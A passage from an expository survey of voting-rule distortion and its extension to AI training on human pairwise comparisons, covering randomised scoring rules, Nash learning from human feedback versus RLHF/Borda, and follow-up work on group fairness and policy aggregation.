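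Ge and colleagues have since computed distortion-minimising choices for utilities that are linear in known features. Their optimisation problem has infinitely many constraints, so they use a procedure that searches for a violated one. They compared the resulting choices with those of standard rules on recommendation data and opinion surveys.

### Exact losses for two to five alternatives

Finding the distortion of a rule, rather than of a single lottery, means searching over all possible votes as well as all utilities. For randomised scoring rules, Ebadian and colleagues make this search manageable by grouping voters into a few types. They number the alternatives from highest to lowest social welfare and use the top-group pattern again. Among alternatives that a voter values equally, the worst ranking puts those with lower social welfare first, since that gives them more points. A voter's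 type then depends only on which alternatives are in the top group, so there are at most 2^m − 2 types for m alternatives, or 30 for five.

The remaining unknowns are the shares of voters of each type. The problem is quadratic because expected welfare is calculated by multiplying probabilities by welfare, and both depend on these shares. It is also non-convex, and no known method solves such problems quickly in general, but standard software finds the exact answer for up to five alternatives.

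They find the best scoring rule by alternating between two steps. The first finds the worst election for the current rule and adds it to a list, and the second finds the best rule against all the elections on the list. The upper and lower limits came within 0.005 of each other after at most nine rounds.

| Distortion, unit-sum utilities | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic scoring rule | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
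| Randomised plurality | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Golden Rule | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Randomised Borda | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Harmonic rule | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Best randomised scoring rule | 1.5 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| Lower bound for any randomised rule | 1.5 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |

The deterministic figures come from a search over a fine grid, so a slightly better rule could lie between the grid points. The bottom row comes from a search for elections in which even the best lottery does badly, so no rule can do better than these values, but the true optimum may be higher.

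For five alternatives, the general theorems place the best possible distortion between 1.12 and 4.47, and the computed values narrow this to between 2.303 and 2.474. A simple points rule's distortion is therefore at most about 7% higher than that of the best rule of any kind. The best points are 66%, 21%, 9%, 4% and 0% of the total, which favours first place more than harmonic points do. Requiring a single winner by points raises the worst-case loss more than fourfold.

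In 2022, Ebadian and colleagues noticed that the optimal distortion for two alternatives, 3/2, is about 1.06√2, and wondered whether the optimum for m alternatives might be close to 1.06√m. For three, four and five alternatives, this estimate falls within the computed range.

The Golden Rule has the best order of growth of any randomised scoring rule, yet the harmonic rule beats it in every column. Ebadian and colleagues attribute this to the constants that order notation hides. Suppose, for example, that all voters rank five alternatives in the same order and value only the first. The harmonic rule picks that alternative with probability 0.44, so its loss is a factor of 2.28. The Golden Rule chooses uniformly at random half the time, which lowers the probability to 0.32 and raises the loss to 3.13, more than the harmonic rule loses in its worst case.

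The uniform half gives alternatives with few points a better chance of being chosen. With five alternatives they need little help, because harmonic points alone give even an alternative that everyone ranks last a probability of 0.09. With thousands of alternatives, that minimum becomes very small, and the benefit of the uniform half outweighs its drawback. Of the two guarantees derived earlier, the Golden Rule's 2√(mH) is smaller than H√m only with 31 or more alternatives, though the rules' exact distortions may cross at a different number.

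### Two alternatives

With two alternatives, as in a referendum or a pairwise comparison, Ebadian and colleagues give a formula for the best lottery. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a and 40% prefer b. Majority rule picks a with certainty and random dictatorship picks it with probability 0.6, but neither is the best choice under unit-sum utilities.

As before, there are two cases to guard against. In one, the supporters of a care only about a and the others are indifferent, with a utility of 1/2 for each alternative. Average utility is then 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b. In the other, the supporters of b care only about b and the rest are indifferent, which gives 0.7 for b and 0.3 for a. Picking a for certain is perfect in the first case and loses a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, in the second. The best lottery makes the two losses equal. If a share α of voters prefer a, this happens when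 a has probability

α(2 − α) ÷ (1 + 2α(1 − α)).

For α = 0.6, the result is 0.84/1.48, or about 0.568, and the loss is a factor of 1.48 in both cases. The linear program would reach the same answer by returning 0.84 for a and 0.64 for b, which sum to the distortion of 1.48.

The best probability for a depends on the objective. The table shows this probability for this 60/40 split, along with the worst-case loss under three ways of deciding. For proportional fairness, the loss is the average factor by which voters' utilities could rise.

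| Objective | Best probability for a | Loss with best lottery | Loss when copying the 60/40 split | Loss when always picking a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, unit-sum | 0.568 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 2.33 |
| Total welfare, unit-range | 0.60 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| Nash welfare | 0.57 | 1.40 | 1.44 | unbounded |
| Proportional fairness | 0.55 | 1.49 | 1.60 | unbounded |

Random dictatorship is optimal for unit-range utilities and close to optimal for unit-sum and Nash welfare. The losses in the last column are unbounded for the two fairness measures because b's supporters may get nothing.

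The unit-range row allows a voter to value both alternatives at 1. Under the stricter definition of unit-range, every voter would value their preferred alternative at 1 and the other at 0. The votes would then reveal the utilities, and majority rule would always choose an alternative with the highest total utility.

For all four objectives, the best lottery's loss is highest when voters split evenly, at 3/2, 4/3, √2 and 3/2 in the order of the table. A lottery helps less as the majority grows, at least for total welfare. If 90% of voters prefer a, then under unit-sum utilities always picking a can lose a factor of 1.22, compared with 1.18 for the best lottery, which still picks b with a 16% chance.

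## What the results mean for training AI on human comparisons

The rules described so far assume that every voter has a firm order of preference. AI developers instead ask each person to compare a few pairs of responses, and that person might choose differently if asked again. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) extends the theory of distortion to such comparisons. Ebadian is not an author, but the paper builds on the same literature as his work and contrasts its results with the √m bound for noise-free rankings. Gölz and colleagues show that inconsistent answers can be useful, because people contradict themselves more often when they care less about the choice.

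### A model of users and their choices

Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt with m possible responses. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and users may disagree completely. This is a weaker assumption than either of the usual utility scales. A randomly drawn user sees two responses, x and y, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives x a probability of

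σ(β × (utility of x − utility of y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A user who values two responses equally picks each half the time. The parameter β sets how strongly choices depend on the difference in utility. At β = 5, a user picks the better response 62% of the time if the utility gap is 0.1 and 99.3% of the time if it is 1. As β grows, choices approach noise-free votes.

Training produces a policy, which gives each response a probability, as a lottery does for alternatives. Developers usually keep this policy close to a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training. Gölz and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ reference probability) over the new policy's responses. They compare the average utility of a method's policy with the best achievable under the same limit on KL divergence. The distortion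 is the worst-case ratio between the two as the number of comparisons goes to infinity, so it measures a loss that more data of the same kind cannot remove.

### Why noise helps

Suppose β is 5 and 20% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and every other response at v. The table shows what happens as v changes.

| v | Average utility of a | Average utility of any other response | Share of comparisons a wins | Share of noise-free votes for a |
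|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0008 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 41% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 26% | 20% |

Without noise, response a loses 80 to 20 in every row, whether it is 250 times as good as the others or half as good. With noisy choices, the 80% who vote against a pick almost at random when v is 0.001, so a gets about half of their choices and nearly all of the minority's.

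The correction is incomplete. At v = 0.1, a is 2.5 times as good as any other response, yet every comparison is about 50/50. At v = 0.2, a is still the best response but loses most of its comparisons. This happens because choice probabilities level off as the utility gap grows. A gap of 1 is ten times a gap of 0.1, but it moves a user's choice probability only about four times as far from 50% (49 percentage points instead of 12). Four times as many users have the small gap, so their effects cancel out.

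If developers could put the same question to one user many times and get independent answers, they could work out that user's utility gaps. But with one comparison from each of many unlabelled users, they see only the population's average choice.

### The loss no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues turn the 50/50 case into a lower bound. If every comparison is a coin toss, the data would look the same if some other response had the role of a. No method can then find a except by luck, and with many responses it will nearly always choose one of the others. As the minority and v shrink together, a's advantage approaches

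(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)).

When each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this bound for large m. The bound is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. With two or more comparisons per user, some methods might be able to use the relationships between one person's answers. But the bound still applies to any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to a response that loses to every other response head to head.

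Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, attains the bound exactly. It treats training as a game between two players, who each choose a policy within the closeness limit. A player's score is the share of comparisons their policy wins minus the share it loses, and the method returns an equilibrium policy. Since the game is symmetric, this policy wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted policy. Without the closeness limit, the method is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

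The proof of the guarantee is short. For any two policies P and Q, Gölz and colleagues show that

(P's win rate against Q) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × (P's average utility) − (σ(β) − 1/2) × (Q's average utility).

Here β/4 is the slope of the choice curve at a gap of zero, where it is steepest, and σ(β) − 1/2 is the curve's total rise between gaps of 0 and 1. Let P be the Nash policy and Q the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The left side is then at least zero, so Q's average utility is at most (β/4) ÷ (σ(β) − 1/2) times P's, a factor equal to the lower bound.

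The guarantee does not depend on the number of responses, m. This matters for language models, which can produce so many different responses that a guarantee with a factor of √m would be useless. To get a plausible value for β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that 1% of the time, a user picks the worst possible response over the best. Then β is about 4.6 and the guarantee is about 2.34, which they call "quite reasonable" for a worst case. A smaller β improves the guarantee, but the error from limited data grows in proportion to 1/β, so training needs more comparisons.

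With two responses and no closeness limit, Nash learning always picks the one that wins more comparisons, whereas the best rule for two alternatives with noise-free votes was a lottery.

### Why RLHF does worse

RLHF fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons, as if they all came from one person. The best fit sets the rewards so that each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If developers draw the two responses in each pair independently, all responses face the same mix of opponents, so a response with a higher reward has a higher share of wins. If no limit keeps the language model close to its starting point, training then moves all the probability to the response with the highest share, which is the Borda winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues noticed this link between RLHF and Borda count in 2023.

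*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects Borda with the familiar complaint that chatbots feel like "the safe average". Borda may contribute to this because it favours consensus options and smooths over sharp disagreement. It can also fail to select a response that beats every other one head to head.

Borda's distortion is unbounded with noise-free rankings, but Gölz and colleagues prove that under their model it is at most the square of the Nash guarantee, or about 6.4 at β = 5. They also prove that for large β it is at least about β, twice the Nash guarantee. The same results hold for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains without a separate reward model, because DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

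The closeness limit can make RLHF far worse. Suppose β is 5 and 97% of users value response c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while the other 3% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Average utility is 0.194 for a and 0.03 for b. But b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c, while a wins 3.2%, because that 3% of users almost always choose b over c. If nearly all comparisons involving a or b are with c, the fitted reward is higher for b than for a.

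This would do no harm if the model could choose c. But suppose the reference model almost never produces c and splits its responses evenly between a and b. A closeness limit of ln 2 lets the trained model move nearly all its probability to either a or b, but not make c common. RLHF then chooses b and loses a factor of more than 6. At β = 10, a similar example in which one user in 5,000 supports b gives a loss of about 500, whereas Nash learning guarantees a factor of 5. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's loss can grow exponentially in β, and can be unbounded if developers do not draw the two responses in each pair independently.

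They apply the same reasoning to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between anonymous responses. A lower-ranked model could be about β times as useful on average as the top one. They also worry that the site showed new and highly ranked models more often, since the ranking can depend heavily on which pairs users see.

### Replies and extensions

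Haghtalab has since co-written a partial defence of RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), with Oko, Ulichney and others. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model produces. In the example above, c dominates the comparisons, but the reference model hardly ever produces it. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two distributions. For a version of RLHF that clips rewards, with closeness penalties in what the paper calls a representative range, the distortion is of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the distributions match, it is of order β, which is optimal up to a constant.

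The exponential result is therefore more a reason for care in collecting data than a judgement on RLHF itself. A developer who gathers comparisons of the current model's outputs should be close to the favourable case, while one who reuses comparisons of another model's outputs may not be. This is an inference from the theorem, since neither paper measures the mismatch in a real training run.

Other researchers have asked which users bear the remaining loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use information about users to give different groups different policies. Their algorithm achieves the Nash bound for every group in a list at once, even if the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison from each user. The amount of data required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size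 of the smallest group.

Personalisation can also beat the best single policy. In the 20/80 example with v = 0.1, giving a to the minority and another option to everyone else raises average utility from 0.2 to 0.28. Brodkey and colleagues also tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees. Their method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are well below typical worst-case bounds. But the researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the test does not show whether people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

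### How far to trust the model

Gölz and colleagues think classical distortion is too pessimistic and gives odd advice. In their view, it wrongly favors plurality, which few voting theorists like, over Borda and over every rule that elects an option that beats all others head to head whenever one exists. They think distortion would be more useful for comparing rules if voters' choices were modeled as random.

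Their bounds are still worst cases, so a method with a worse bound may do better with real users. The analysis also treats each prompt separately and assumes that training can produce the ideal policy for each one, whereas real models generalise from some prompts to others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes a step towards modelling structure shared across prompts. It proves that if utilities are linear in known features, alignment is a case of linear social choice, the setting Ge and colleagues studied for rankings.

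Another weakness is that the model gives everyone the same β, so more consistent choices imply stronger preferences. A user who always notices and rejects American spelling would appear to care about it intensely, while a careless user with a great deal at stake would appear indifferent. The old problem of comparing one person's utility with another's therefore remains, because the comparison depends on assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

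Gölz and colleagues also say that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population. They suggest the work on proportional fairness by Ebadian and co-authors as one possible way to extend their model, and ask whether a little more information could overcome the lower bound. Ebadian's papers are relevant to both the extension and the question about information.

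### Ebadian's closest work

*Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* (Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, 2024) studies which comparisons to ask for when nobody can rank everything, with RLHF as its motivating example. The paper measures dissatisfaction by distance, and metric distortion is the voters' total distance from the winner divided by the smallest total distance to any alternative. If each voter answers at most t comparisons about m alternatives, the best distortion is of order m/t. No procedure can improve on this order because some alternative appears in so few questions that most voters never compare it with anything, and those voters could all be close to it or all far away. A knockout procedure achieves this order while visiting each voter only once. It takes t + 1 alternatives at a time and asks a new group of voters to choose one of them, half by naming favourites and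 half by vetoing. With 100 alternatives and ten questions per voter, the best guarantee lies between 9 and 81. If the organiser must fix all questions in advance, the best distortion worsens to order m²/t.

Ebadian and colleagues warn that their bounds become "completely impractical" when the number of alternatives is enormous, as with every possible statement in a natural language. The same presumably applies to a language model's possible responses. But their worst case may depend on which voters answered which questions. Gölz and colleagues draw users at random, so those who compare a given response are typical of the population. AI training that assigns questions at random might therefore do better than m/t suggests, though neither paper proves this.

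In *Every Bit Helps* (2025), Ebadian and Shah add a few questions about strength of preference. Each of n voters ranks m alternatives and then states an exact utility for λ of them. For any fixed λ, the best distortion is of order min(n, m)^(1/λ), with no restriction on utilities and no lottery. With 1,000 alternatives and more than 1,000 voters, that is about 1,000 for one question, 32 for two and 10 for three, ignoring constants. Voters first report how much they value their favourite alternative. Those who report higher values get more weight in choosing an approximately stable committee, and each voter then reports how much they value their favourite member. Further rounds use smaller committees. The paper's examples concern doctors sharing a medical building, and its main text does not discuss AI training. A possible inference for RLHF is that it could be worth occasionally asking people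 how much better one response is than another. However, the theorem assumes full rankings and exact, comparable answers, and Ebadian and Shah warn that the reported utilities may be noisy.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) addresses AI value alignment when several people want different things from one system that acts over time. Each person has a reward function that scores the system's behaviour. Adding up the rewards is unreliable, because doubling one person's rewards can change the outcome without changing what that person wants. Alamdari and colleagues instead score a policy, for each person, by the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better. They prove that some policy always reaches a share of at least 1/e, about 37%, for everyone at once, and that no higher share can be guaranteed.

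Finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is computationally hard, even approximately, but searching for the highest share that everyone can reach is practical if these shares can be estimated. In simulations of a system that monitors five warehouses, this search gave the most equal results. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the Gini index of inequality, where 0 is perfect equality, was 0.02, compared with 0.44 for maximising total reward. The fairness guarantee does not limit the loss of total welfare, and it assumes that each person's reward function is already known up to scale. To apply the method to RLHF, developers would have to learn the preferences of each person or group separately, which they cannot do with a single pooled reward model.
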